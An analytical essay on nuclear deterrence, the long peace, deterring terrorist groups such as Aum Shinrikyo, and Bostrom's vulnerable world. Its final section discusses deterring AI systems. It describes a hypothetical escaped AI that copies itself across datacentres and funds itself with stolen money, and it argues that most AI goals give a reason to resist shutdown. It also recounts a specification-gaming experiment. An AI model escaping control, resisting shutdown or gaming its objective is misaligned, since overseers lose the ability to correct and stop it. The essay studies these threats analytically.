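Waltz did not expect the spread of nuclear weapons to end bipolarity, because he thought no third country could compete militarily with the superpowers. China is now the country most likely to compete with them. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that it had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. It had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, but kept most of its warheads in storage, with perhaps 34 deployed.

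China may pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, still only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile. To do so, it would have to add roughly 75 to 95 a year, several times the estimated increase in 2025.

In their paper for the Atlantic Council, Lieber and Press consider a joint Russian and Chinese attack on American nuclear forces extremely unlikely. They worry more about the "third man in" problem. If the United States retaliated against a Russian first strike, it might have too few weapons left to deter China. Knowing this, Russia might doubt that the United States would retaliate.

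Suppose a country needs 300 warheads to retaliate against one rival's military targets, and a first strike destroys 70 percent of whatever it has. Against one rival it needs 1,000 warheads, since 300 would survive. To do the same against two rivals in turn, it needs about 4,330:

1. The first rival's attack leaves 1,300.
2. Retaliating uses 300, which leaves 1,000.
3. The second rival's attack leaves 300 for another retaliation.

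The larger force could aim four warheads at each of the 1,000 held by a rival. The rival cannot tell by looking at the force whether most of its warheads are reserved for other adversaries, so the rival has a reason to build more.

Two countries can both be satisfied with equal forces, but three countries cannot each have as many weapons as the other two combined. If A has as many weapons as B and C together, and B has as many as A and C together, then C must have none.

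Some American analysts want to deploy as many as 3,500 nuclear weapons. The quickest way would be to add warheads to existing missiles, about 400 to those on land and 500 to 1,000 to those on the submarines usually at sea. New START would have prevented this, but it has expired. Critics expect Russia and China to respond by building more weapons.

Lieber and Press propose threatening cities in retaliation for the most extreme attacks, while keeping the ability to strike military targets in other cases. If 100 warheads were enough for each retaliation, the calculation above would give about 1,440 warheads, close to what the United States already deploys, instead of 4,330. The main objection is that since 2013 American policy has forbidden deliberately targeting civilians. Lieber and Press answer that retaliation against military targets would kill millions of civilians anyway, because many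 of those targets are in or near cities.

Their proposal reduces what the United States needs, but Russia and China would still have to decide what they need. Nuclear forces last for decades and may outlast alliances. Chinese officials may worry that a future Russian government will side with the United States, and they have to decide now how many missiles to build in case it does.

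## Whether deterrence explains the long peace

The long peace is the absence of direct war between the great powers since 1945. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, who named it, wrote in 1986 that the Cold War had produced "the longest period of stability in relations among the great powers" that century (quoted in International Policy Digest). Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so the peace dates only from 1953 if China was already a great power.

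Gaddis, like Waltz, attributed the long peace to nuclear weapons and bipolarity, the two features that most clearly set the postwar world apart from earlier ones. The best evidence for their view is how often great powers had fought before. Using the record of the past five centuries, the political scientist Jack Levy estimated that the chance of 44 years without a great-power war was about 0.5 percent, which implies roughly one war every eight years. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, get a higher figure from a shorter record. They list nine wars between major powers from 1816 to 1945, and at that rate the chance of none in 42 years is about 5 percent.

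In 1979 Waltz attributed the peace mainly to bipolarity, but by 1990 he was calling nuclear weapons one of its "twin pillars". We can't tell from the Cold War alone which mattered more, because both began at about the same time. The years since 1991 are slight evidence for nuclear weapons, since bipolarity ended and the great powers still have not fought each other.

### Mueller's case that the bomb was irrelevant

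John Mueller (1988), in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, pointed out that nuclear weapons could have prevented a world war only if one would have happened without them, which he doubted. The Second World War had killed about 50 million people, and few who had lived through it wanted another. The United States and the Soviet Union had emerged dominant in their own regions, so neither had a grievance worth a world war. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over invasion, and both governments believed that a small war could grow into a large one.

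Mueller argued that even if the Soviet army had overrun Western Europe, it could not have stopped the United States from mobilising as it had after 1941. Stalin knew how much the United States could produce, because during the war it had sent him 409,526 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots while fighting Germany and Japan itself. Nuclear weapons also did not prevent the Korean War, which began when the United States had a vast lead in them.

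Mueller saw the peace as part of a longer trend away from war. The Netherlands gave up great-power competition in 1713 and Sweden in 1721. Before 1914 many Europeans still thought war natural and even healthy, but the First World War turned most of them against it. From 1945 to 1988 the 48 richest countries fought almost no wars among themselves, and nuclear weapons had little to do with the peace between some of them, such as Spain and Italy. Mueller (2020) later argued that this aversion to war, more than American power, keeps the peace.

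An obvious objection to Mueller's argument is that memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller answered that almost no one in Europe except Hitler was willing to risk another total war, and that the First World War had barely touched Japan. He conceded that nuclear weapons might help if another leader like Hitler took power, but called this "extra insurance against unlikely calamity". This is a significant concession, because governments keep nuclear weapons largely for that purpose.

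### Jervis's reply

Mueller compared nuclear war to jumping from the 50th floor and conventional war to jumping from the 5th. He argued that the first is more terrifying, but that anyone even slightly satisfied with life will do neither. Jervis (1988), in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, replied that people do survive conventional wars. Most Germans and Japanese lived through the Second World War, and many later prospered. Britain and France gained little from it, but they were better off than if Hitler had won. No country could expect to be better off after an all-out nuclear war than if it had made the concessions needed to avoid one.

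The speed of the damage also matters. A conventional war takes years to do enormous damage, so governments have time to negotiate. Nuclear weapons could do more damage in hours or days, so a leader cannot count on having time to stop the war.

Jervis's most important point is that leaders can hope to win a conventional war quickly and with few losses. Germany won quickly in 1940 and Israel in 1967, and for years most American officials thought the Soviet Union could win a conventional war in Europe with few losses. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* similarly argues that there was no doubt about what nuclear weapons would do, which made a cunning surprise attack less tempting.

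The running example can illustrate both positions. Suppose the attacker would lose 100 in a long conventional war and 1,000 in a nuclear war, while the gain is still 10 and r − f is still 0.4355.

| Attacker's belief | Penalty, conventional war | Penalty, nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of escaping the full cost | 43.6 | 435.5 |
| 90% chance of a quick victory at no cost | 4.4 | 43.6 |

Mueller is right about the first row, where either penalty is enough to deter. In the second row, only the nuclear penalty exceeds the gain. Nuclear weapons therefore matter most when a leader thinks he can win quickly, a belief leaders have held many times.

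Jervis agreed with Mueller that the superpowers were basically satisfied and that Hitler was exceptional. But satisfied countries have fought before, when one country's steps to protect itself threatened another. He argued that nuclear weapons also help prevent such wars, because nobody can see mutual devastation as a route to security.

### Satisfaction, trade, democracy and norms

If neither superpower wanted anything enough to start a war over it, deterrence prevented little. Siverson and Ward note that the United States and Russia have not fought a war since the United States was founded in 1789, although for long periods they had territorial disputes, little trade, and other features common among states that do fight. Their peace is therefore much older than nuclear weapons, but for much of it they were far apart and had few reasons to fight.

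Other explanations for the long peace are trade, which gives countries more to lose from war, and democracy, since democracies rarely fight each other. *Theories of War in an Era of Leading-Power Peace* (Jervis, 2004) describes the United States, Western Europe and Japan as a "security community", a group of countries among which war is unthinkable. This suggests that the long peace has at least two parts with different causes. Trade and democracy may explain why France and Germany stopped fighting, but they are less likely to explain why the superpowers didn't fight, because the two countries traded little with each other and the Soviet Union was not a democracy.

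The evidence on trade is also disputed. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* (2024) repeated an earlier study of trade ties and military disputes, with wars rather than disputes as the outcome, and found no effect. Wars are so rare that this test could easily miss a modest effect.

The norm against conquest is a better candidate for explaining the peace between the superpowers, because it applied to both. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids the use of force against another country's territory, and governments have mostly refused to recognise conquests since then. Iraq still seized Kuwait in 1990, and Russia has annexed parts of Ukraine. It is hard to tell how much the norm restrained the superpowers, since they had other reasons not to attack each other's territory.

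### Fear of war and threats of war

In *Deterrence and the Cold War* (1995), Lebow and Stein used declassified documents and interviews with Soviet and American officials to study the crises of 1962 and 1973. They distinguish the "reality" of deterrence, which was that a nuclear war would have been a catastrophe for both countries, from the "strategy" of using arms build-ups, deployments and threats to exploit the fear of such a war.

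They conclude that the strategy of deterrence helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev's false claims of nuclear superiority led Kennedy to speed up the American build-up. That build-up, the American missiles in Turkey and American claims of superiority then helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba. Kennedy publicly warned against this after Khrushchev had decided to do it, and the warning made it harder for Kennedy to tolerate the missiles once he discovered them.

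After the crisis began, fear of war pushed both leaders towards a compromise. The United States had about 3,500 warheads for a strategic attack and the Soviet Union perhaps 300, but this advantage did not reassure Kennedy's advisers. McNamara recalled a CIA estimate that the Soviets might land 30 in retaliation, and said no president would have accepted that.

Brezhnev feared escalation and had ruled out sending troops to Egypt before the American alert of October 1973. The alert therefore had nothing to deter, and it left Soviet leaders angry and humiliated.

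Lebow and Stein also had scholars and former officials rank Soviet challenges from 1947 to 1985 by seriousness, then compared the results with the nuclear balance. The challenges were most serious in 1948–1952 and 1959–1962, when the United States was far ahead, with a smaller peak in 1979–1982. The Soviet Union was restrained from 1982 to 1985, when some Americans thought it had the advantage. This pattern does not support the view that American superiority kept Moscow in check. But three peaks are too few to establish that American superiority provoked Soviet challenges, and some American build-ups were responses to those challenges.

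Mutual vulnerability makes D in the inequality large for both sides, but a threat that raises w may also raise f, the risk of being struck anyway. Lebow and Stein's cases are good evidence that governments underestimated this side effect. Their argument about how much the threats achieved overall is weaker, because Achen and Snidal's objection to studying only crises applies here too. Former officials also had reason to remember their own side as defensive.

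The cases do not fully settle the dispute between Mueller and Jervis. McNamara said that Kennedy mainly feared a conventional war with the Soviet Union, while other advisers remembered nuclear danger as the main concern. Lebow and Stein found no evidence that Kennedy or Khrushchev had worked out what kind of war might follow. Lebow and Stein attribute the peace partly to fear of war and partly to both governments being relatively satisfied with what they already had.

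### Comparing pairs of countries

Statistical studies compare many pairs of states over many years instead of relying on a handful of crises. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that the odds of war were much lower when both states had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and war were more likely when only one had them.

Earlier work had implied that two nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used different statistical methods and found no significant difference.

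An estimated protective effect of 2.7 million is a sign of too little data. If no nuclear pair in a sample fights a war, some statistical models will estimate an effect almost as large as the software allows. By 2000 the nuclear states had accumulated only about 600 pair-years, where a pair-year is one pair of countries for one year. Suppose an ordinary pair has a 1 in 2,000 chance of war each year. Even if nuclear weapons had no effect, there would be a 74 percent chance of no war in 600 pair-years. If the Kargil conflict of 1999 is counted as a war, the nuclear rate becomes 1 in 600, which is higher than the assumed ordinary rate. Bell and Miller's result therefore undermines the claim of an enormous effect, but it does not show that there is no effect.

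Results for less serious conflicts are also unsettled. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict when only one state had the bomb, and suggested that states expand their interests after acquiring it. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalysed their data, allowing for differences between pairs of countries, and found that the effect was not robust. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagree because they overlooked indirect conflict. Using a new measure of such conflict, it found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. This fits the superpowers' record of arming each other's enemies, and it means that studying only direct wars can overstate how peaceful nuclear rivals are.

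### Looking for a break in 1945

Another kind of test is to check whether war itself became rarer. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) restates results that Clauset first published in 2018. He used the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, and called the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths each, "large".

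| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars seem to have become half as common after 1939. To see whether chance could explain this, Clauset simulated histories in which the chance of a war being large stayed constant. He kept the wars' real starting dates but drew each war's size at random from the list of actual sizes. Sixty-two percent of these histories included a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

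He then found that the postwar pattern would have to last about 100 more years after 2003 to stand out from chance by the usual statistical standard. Even a world with no large wars at all would have reached that point only a few decades sooner, and the war in Ukraine has since ruled out that scenario.

Large wars account for so much of all battle deaths that a long quiet period is weak evidence of what will follow. The median war in the longer record killed about 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed more than 16 million. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studied how wars grow, using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. Within a war, deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold from one year to the next as to fall tenfold. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating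 further. The finding on wars between states rests on only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 conflicts, but it supports the belief, central to Mueller's argument, that a small war between great powers might not have stayed small.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb reached a similar conclusion from a much longer record. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives an average wait of 136 years between conflicts with at least 10 million casualties. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, the chance of none in 70 years is about 60 percent. Adjusting past casualties for the growth of the world's population cuts the average wait to 52 years and that chance to about 26 percent.

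Scholars disagree about whether war has declined partly because of the adjustment for population. Dividing war deaths by a fast-growing world population nearly always makes war appear to be declining, but Clauset sees little evidence that deaths rise in proportion to population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) tested the risk of death in battle from 1816 to 2007 and found no decline in the unadjusted data, though it cites other work that finds one.

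None of these tests directly measures whether deterrence worked. The postwar wars in Clauset's data include Korea and Vietnam, and nobody claimed that nuclear weapons would prevent every war of that size. The superpowers could have deterred each other while the world as a whole stayed as violent as before. Clauset also accepts that his data may hide real changes, because 95 wars is a small sample and peace in Europe may have coincided with more war elsewhere.

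Siverson and Ward counted every 42-year stretch of unbroken peace between two major powers from 1816 to 2000. They counted overlapping stretches separately, so Britain and the United States, at peace for 103 years, contributed 62. Across all pairs, they found 881 stretches in 2,660 years of peace, or 33 percent, and took this as evidence that the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union was not unusual. Their table wrongly treats France and Russia as at peace during the Crimean War and contains a few other errors, but correcting them only lowers the figure to about 30 percent.

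That percentage does not measure the chance that two rivals will avoid war for 42 years, because a few very long periods of peace supply most of the stretches and the calculation leaves out the years of war. Siverson and Ward's comparison with 1871 to 1913 is more useful. In those years an average of 20 pairs of major powers could have fought, compared with 12 after 1947, yet the great powers of Europe also stayed at peace with each other until 1914.

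### One history and no control group

Foreign Affairs quotes Gaddis as writing that the postwar nations "lucked into a system of international relations", by which he meant that nobody had designed it. A more troubling possibility is that the system was dangerous and the world was lucky to survive it.

Suppose the chance of nuclear war was 1 percent a year. The chance of 45 quiet years is then 0.99⁴⁵, or 64 percent.

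| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 45 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 5% | 10% |

By the usual statistical standard, 45 years of peace rule out only a yearly risk above about 6.4 percent. They are still some evidence of safety, since someone who started out thinking 0.1 percent and 2 percent were equally likely should end up about 70 percent confident in the lower figure.

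Even this may be too generous, because people can study the record only if they survived. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, every historian would find a peaceful past, however great the danger had been. A war in 1962 would probably have left many survivors, so the bias is smaller than it would be in that extreme case. If war would have halved the chance that anyone was left to do the calculation, the 70 percent falls to 63 percent.

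There is also no Cold War without nuclear weapons to compare with the real one. Cutting the yearly chance of a great-power war from 2 percent to 1 percent would have been a great achievement, but it would have raised the chance of 45 peaceful years only from 40 percent to 64 percent. We therefore could not tell from the peace alone whether the weapons had that effect.

People have mistaken a quiet period for progress before. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes the British historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was clearly in decline. Before the recent Crimean War, he noted, "we had remained at peace for nearly forty years".

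### What follows for the conditions

The length of the peace is therefore weak evidence that any particular condition made deterrence stable. Records of what leaders feared and did are better evidence, though they cover only a few crises.

Kennedy, Khrushchev and Brezhnev all held back or made concessions because they feared war. Their decisions give the most support to the first two conditions, that leaders had something to lose and cared about losing it. It is unclear how much of their fear depended on nuclear weapons.

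The case that deterrence requires a large, secure retaliatory force is weaker. Kennedy was cautious even when the Soviet Union might have landed only 30 warheads, and the peace held before both sides had secure forces. But no leader in those years was desperate enough to attack, so the period doesn't show whether exposed forces would invite an attack from a leader who was. Believable threats have a mixed record, since they helped bring on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and were unnecessary in 1973. The threat to defend Western Europe is harder to judge because nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have attacked without it.

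The peace began before the hotline and the first spy satellites existed, so neither was necessary at the start, though both may have reduced the danger later. Nobody launched a nuclear attack, so states' ability to attribute one was never tested. The false alarms tested only whether officers could recognise that no attack was under way.

The peace has lasted 35 years since the Soviet Union broke up, but for most of that time the United States was far stronger than any other country. Those years therefore provide little evidence about whether peace would last among three countries with large nuclear arsenals.

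## Which conditions are missing with a small group

The evidence on the long peace comes from governments, which have capitals and populations to protect. A group of a few people or a few hundred might also be able to cause mass death, but it meets far fewer of the eight conditions.

| Condition | With a small group | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Something to lose | No cities or territory, only members' lives, freedom, money and cause | Partial |
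| Leaders who care about losing it | Some members accept death, others don't | Partial; total for a few groups |
| Forces that survive a first strike | The state's forces survive, but a raid can destroy the group's | Partial |
| Believable threats | Punishing the group puts no cities at risk | None |
| Warning and attribution | No launch to detect, and perhaps no claim of responsibility | Partial |
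| Communication | Often nobody can speak for all the members | Partial; total if the state doesn't know the group exists |
| Knowledge of the other's arsenal | The weapon may be in a rented building | Nearly total |
| A small number of players | No limit on the number of groups | Total |

The threat of punishment is easier to believe than it was in the Cold War. A government that promises to hunt down a terrorist group does not put its own cities at risk, so w, the chance that it has the will to respond, is close to 1.

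The state also needs no special second-strike force, since a small group can't destroy its army and police. But police who discover the group's weapon have a strong reason to raid at once, so the state can't credibly promise to leave the group alone if the group holds back. As a result, f, the chance of being struck anyway, rises sharply once the group thinks the police have found the weapon.

Suppose the gain from an attack is again 10, but the group would lose only 20 if punished. The state has a 30 percent chance of identifying the group (a = 0.3), a 90 percent chance of then reaching its members (s = 0.9), and is certain to act (w = 1). The chance of punishment, r, is 0.3 × 0.9 × 1, or 0.27. If f is 0.05, the expected penalty for attacking is (0.27 − 0.05) × 20, or 4.4, which is less than the gain of 10 and so too low to deter. With the same probabilities, a superpower with 1,000 to lose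 would face an expected penalty of 220.

| Case | a | f | D | Expected penalty | Does it exceed G = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to identify | 0.3 | 0.05 | 20 | 4.4 | No |
| Almost sure to be identified | 0.97 | 0.05 | 20 | 16.5 | Yes |
| The same, but expects a raid anyway | 0.97 | 0.5 | 20 | 7.5 | No |
| The same, but has little to lose | 0.97 | 0.05 | 5 | 4.1 | No |

Good detective work can therefore deter some groups, but not a group that expects to be raided whatever it does or one that cares little about being caught.

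### One failure among many

When many groups are capable of a mass attack, a threat that nearly always works may still fail to prevent one. Suppose there are 1,000 such groups, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of attacking despite the threat. The chance that none attacks in a given year is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one attack is about 63 percent.

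| Capable groups | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

To keep the total risk from 1,000 groups at 1 percent a year, each group's yearly chance of attacking would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

The calculation assumes that the groups act independently, but one attack may inspire others, and a crackdown may frighten many groups at once. If attacks come in clusters, more years pass without any, but the average is still one a year. The result also depends heavily on the number of capable groups, which nobody knows.

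### Holding a group's cause at risk

*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) argues that states can deter most terrorist groups. It answers the common objections that terrorists are irrational, that they are too committed to fear punishment, and that they have no "return address" to retaliate against.

Groups usually rank their goals and choose tactics that serve them. Even suicide bombing spread because it won concessions from democracies.

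Commitment is a harder problem, but a bomber who is willing to die depends on financiers, suppliers and sympathisers who may not be. A plot also takes time. Preparations for the September 11 attacks took about five years, and at the start nobody could be sure they would succeed. Suppose a helper values success at 100 and punishment at −30. When the plot has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, helping is worth only 5 to him, so a 20 percent chance of punishment, worth −6, is enough to stop him. The day before the attack, when the chance of success may be 80 percent, the same threat is far too weak. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore want states to threaten punishment for early steps, such as raising money.

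A group's most committed members may still care about their cause. Most of the 42 foreign groups on the American terrorist list in 2005 were fighting mainly local conflicts. The United States could threaten to help a group's local enemy, or offer to stay out of the conflict if the group kept away from al-Qaida. The United States can damage a cause without finding every member, by blocking funds or arming the government the group is fighting.

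Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a Muslim separatist group in the southern Philippines that had let foreign militants train in its camps. After September 2001 the American and Philippine governments threatened to have the group listed as a terrorist organisation, and the United States later warned that the group's region would lose $30 million in aid. In November 2002 the group promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and its ally Jemaah Islamiah, and it later gave intelligence to the Philippine army.

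The American and Philippine governments used force against a smaller group nearby, Abu Sayyaf. In 2002 about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops took part in an operation that killed several hundred of the group's members. Most of the leaders survived, and the group moved to another island and went on bombing.

The comparison shows that threats can make a local group break with a global one. But the Moro front had known bases, and it wanted autonomy, which a government could grant in part and later withdraw. It was also giving up only an alliance, rather than a weapon that could kill thousands.

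Trager and Zagorcheva also cite a 1996 agreement in which Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed movement, promised not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. They judged that the agreement had generally limited the conflict. The restraint lasted about ten years, until Israel and Hezbollah went to war in July 2006.

They also have a partial answer for when there are too many groups to pursue. A state can threaten to concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous, which gives each group a reason to be less violent than the others. This works only with groups that the state knows about and that can gain something from limited violence.

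Trager and Zagorcheva accept that no threat can deter a highly committed group that wants the exact opposite of what the state wants. Such a group may hold back for a while, but only to prepare a larger attack. In the case of the United States, they thought only parts of al-Qaida fit this description.

### Why a state would keep its bomb

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that no government, even a friendly one, would risk giving a nuclear weapon to a group that cannot build its own. Using terrorists makes sense only for a leader who fears retaliation and expects to stay anonymous, since a leader who didn't fear it could attack directly.

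An attacker's chance of staying anonymous can be estimated from conventional terrorism. Investigators identified the culprits in 73 percent of high-casualty attacks (Belfer Center, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*) and in 36 of the 37 attacks that killed at least ten people on the soil of the United States or a major ally (Lieber and Press 2013, *The Sham of All Fears*). Across terrorist attacks of all sizes, they identified the culprits in only 40 to 45 percent (Leah 2013, *Article Review 25*). Governments evidently search harder after a large attack.

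It would then be fairly easy to identify the group's sponsor. A government would give a nuclear weapon only to a group it had long trusted, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. In 2013 Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

Thirty-seven attacks is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86 percent. Even at that rate, a government would be risking its country on very poor odds. The argument's main limitation is that it covers only deliberate transfers by a government. Press acknowledged that a collapsing state might lose a weapon to a rogue commander, and Leah pointed out that the material might come from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. The argument also has little bearing on weapons that a group can make without a state's help.

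### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made its own nerve gas. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, but about a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the crimes. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) describes the cult's weapons programmes, drawing on interviews with former leaders published in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011).

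Asahara first taught that his followers could avert an apocalypse, and later that only they would survive it. He apparently decided to hasten the apocalypse after the cult spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary election and won hardly any votes.

That year, members sprayed liquid from trucks near the parliament, the Imperial Palace and two American naval bases, hoping to spread botulinum toxin. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax bacteria from a roof in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, probably because the group never obtained dangerous strains. Neighbours complained about the smell in 1993, and police took samples that nobody tested until 1995.

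Aum did fear punishment. In autumn 1990, police arrested three of its leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The police did not know the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but its leaders thought a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. This supports Trager and Zagorcheva's advice to punish early steps, since even arrests on an unrelated charge stopped the work. But the cult resumed it in 1992, and Bleek thinks the lack of consequences for its earlier crimes emboldened it.

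The police took a long time to connect Aum with nerve gas and even longer to act:

- 27 June 1994: Aum released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. The local police concentrated on an innocent resident.
- 16 November: A police laboratory found traces of sarin in soil from near an Aum facility.
- 15 December: Senior officers decided that it was too early for a search.
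- 28 February 1995: Aum members kidnapped a man in Tokyo, which brought in the capital's much larger police force.
- 17 March: Officers effectively settled on a raid on 22 March.
- 20 March: Aum released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. Fourteen people died, and more than 6,000 suffered injuries.

Most of these dates come from The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025). A government can't deter a group from using weapons that the government doesn't know about. Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation, told The Japan Times (2025) that the police did not see Aum as dangerous when he took charge in September 1993.

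Aum apparently meant the subway attack as a diversion, according to *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of Kakimi's book. WWRN's *Aum tip preceded attack* reports that the national police chief of the time later said he had received a tip that Aum expected a raid on 22 March and might act first. With f close to 1, the threat of punishment gave the cult almost no reason to hold back.

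Trager and Zagorcheva's other methods would probably have done little by then. Aum had wanted seats in parliament in 1990, but now it wanted an apocalypse, and no government could offer a partial concession toward that. Threatening its less committed members would not have helped much either, since many of the people who staffed the weapons plants seem not to have known what they were making.

In Lieber and Press's figures, the subway attack counts as a success for attribution because police raided the cult two days later. The Matsumoto attack killed fewer than ten people, so it falls outside their count of attacks on allied soil. Yet Matsumoto mattered most for prevention, because the police had almost nine months after it to stop the subway attack.

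### "Easy nukes"

Nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if the weapons had been easy to make. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that a piece of metal, some glass and a battery are enough to build one.

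Szilard could try to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stay silent he would have to tell them why. A government could ban nuclear physics, but students would guess the reason, and foreign scientists would find the method themselves. Nobody could remove all the glass and metal from the world. Before long many people would know how to destroy a city, and some would do it.

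Bostrom calls people who would help destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people today. Deterrence would fail against them even if the police were certain to catch every one, because they would accept the punishment.

The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead release a germ that killed billions, one success anywhere would be a global catastrophe, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

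He doesn't claim that such an invention is coming, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it isn't. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

### Substitutes for punishment

Denying groups the materials for an attack works on all of them at once. If only 10 of the 1,000 groups could get those materials, the yearly chance of an attack would fall from 63 percent to about 1 percent, even if no group's motives changed.

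Nuclear weapons suit this approach because a group can get one only through a state's action or negligence, as the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* explains. It counts nine nuclear-armed states and 26 with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years more likely than not, but none has happened, probably in part because the material is hard to get.

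Biology has no such bottleneck, because living material can be grown from a small sample. Bostrom suggests screening laboratory staff and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. These rules would slow honest researchers too, and would not help against a weapon made from common materials.

Defences can reduce what an attacker gains. Trager and Zagorcheva think stronger targets discourage groups of every kind, though some groups will look for easier targets. Al-Qaida bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because they were less well protected than those in the Middle East. Bostrom wants governments to speed up protective technologies, such as systems for detecting disease outbreaks, and to delay the most dangerous technologies. But there may never be a good defence against a nuclear explosion.

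The remaining option is to stop people before they act. Bostrom describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of the world's output.

False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose the software caught all 8,000 plotters in a world of 8 billion people but wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public might support locking up 100 innocent people for each plotter.

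Such a system could also protect a dictator from revolt or help a majority suppress unpopular beliefs. Every country would have to take part, since one unwatched laboratory might be enough to cause a disaster. Enforcing this would require a world authority, and people who would abuse that authority could gain control of it. Bostrom acknowledges these dangers and does not say whether the benefits outweigh them.

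Waiting for clear evidence of a threat may not be safe either, because surveillance on this scale would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might spread within days. Bostrom's compromise is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. A critic he quotes replies that the system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if the wrong people gained control of it.

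## Which conditions are missing with an AI system or a race to build one

Once the police knew who Aum Shinrikyo's leaders were, they could arrest them. An AI system that worked against its developers would have no body to arrest, and it might be running in many places at once. A race between governments to build powerful AI is a different problem, because the adversaries are still states with cities and leaders, and each wants to prevent the others' research project.

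### An AI system as the adversary

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that an AI system would be a strategic adversary only if it had goals that conflict with human ones, could anticipate what people will do, and had a moderate amount of power. People can switch off a weaker system, and Salib and Goldstein put present-day systems in that class. A much stronger one might have nothing to fear from people, so deterrence matters for systems between the two. The argument does not require the system to be conscious, only to act as if it had goals.

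Such a system has no territory, but whatever its goal, it needs chips and electricity, which people own for now. It can achieve nothing once it is off, so shutdown could be a large loss (D). That loss is uncertain if the system has copies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical escaped system that copies itself across scattered datacentres and pays for its plans with stolen money. If there are 100 copies and the authorities have a 95 percent chance of finding each one, their chance of finding all of them is about 0.6 percent. Copies with identical goals might act as a single decision-maker and might not care which of them survived.

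Developers also cannot be sure what a system values. In one experiment that Salib and Goldstein describe, researchers wanted a program to stack a red block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red block. It learned to flip the red block over instead. A threat could likewise fail if it targets the goal the designers intended rather than the one the system learned. Still, almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running, so shutdown should matter to most systems, but they would also have a reason to prevent it.

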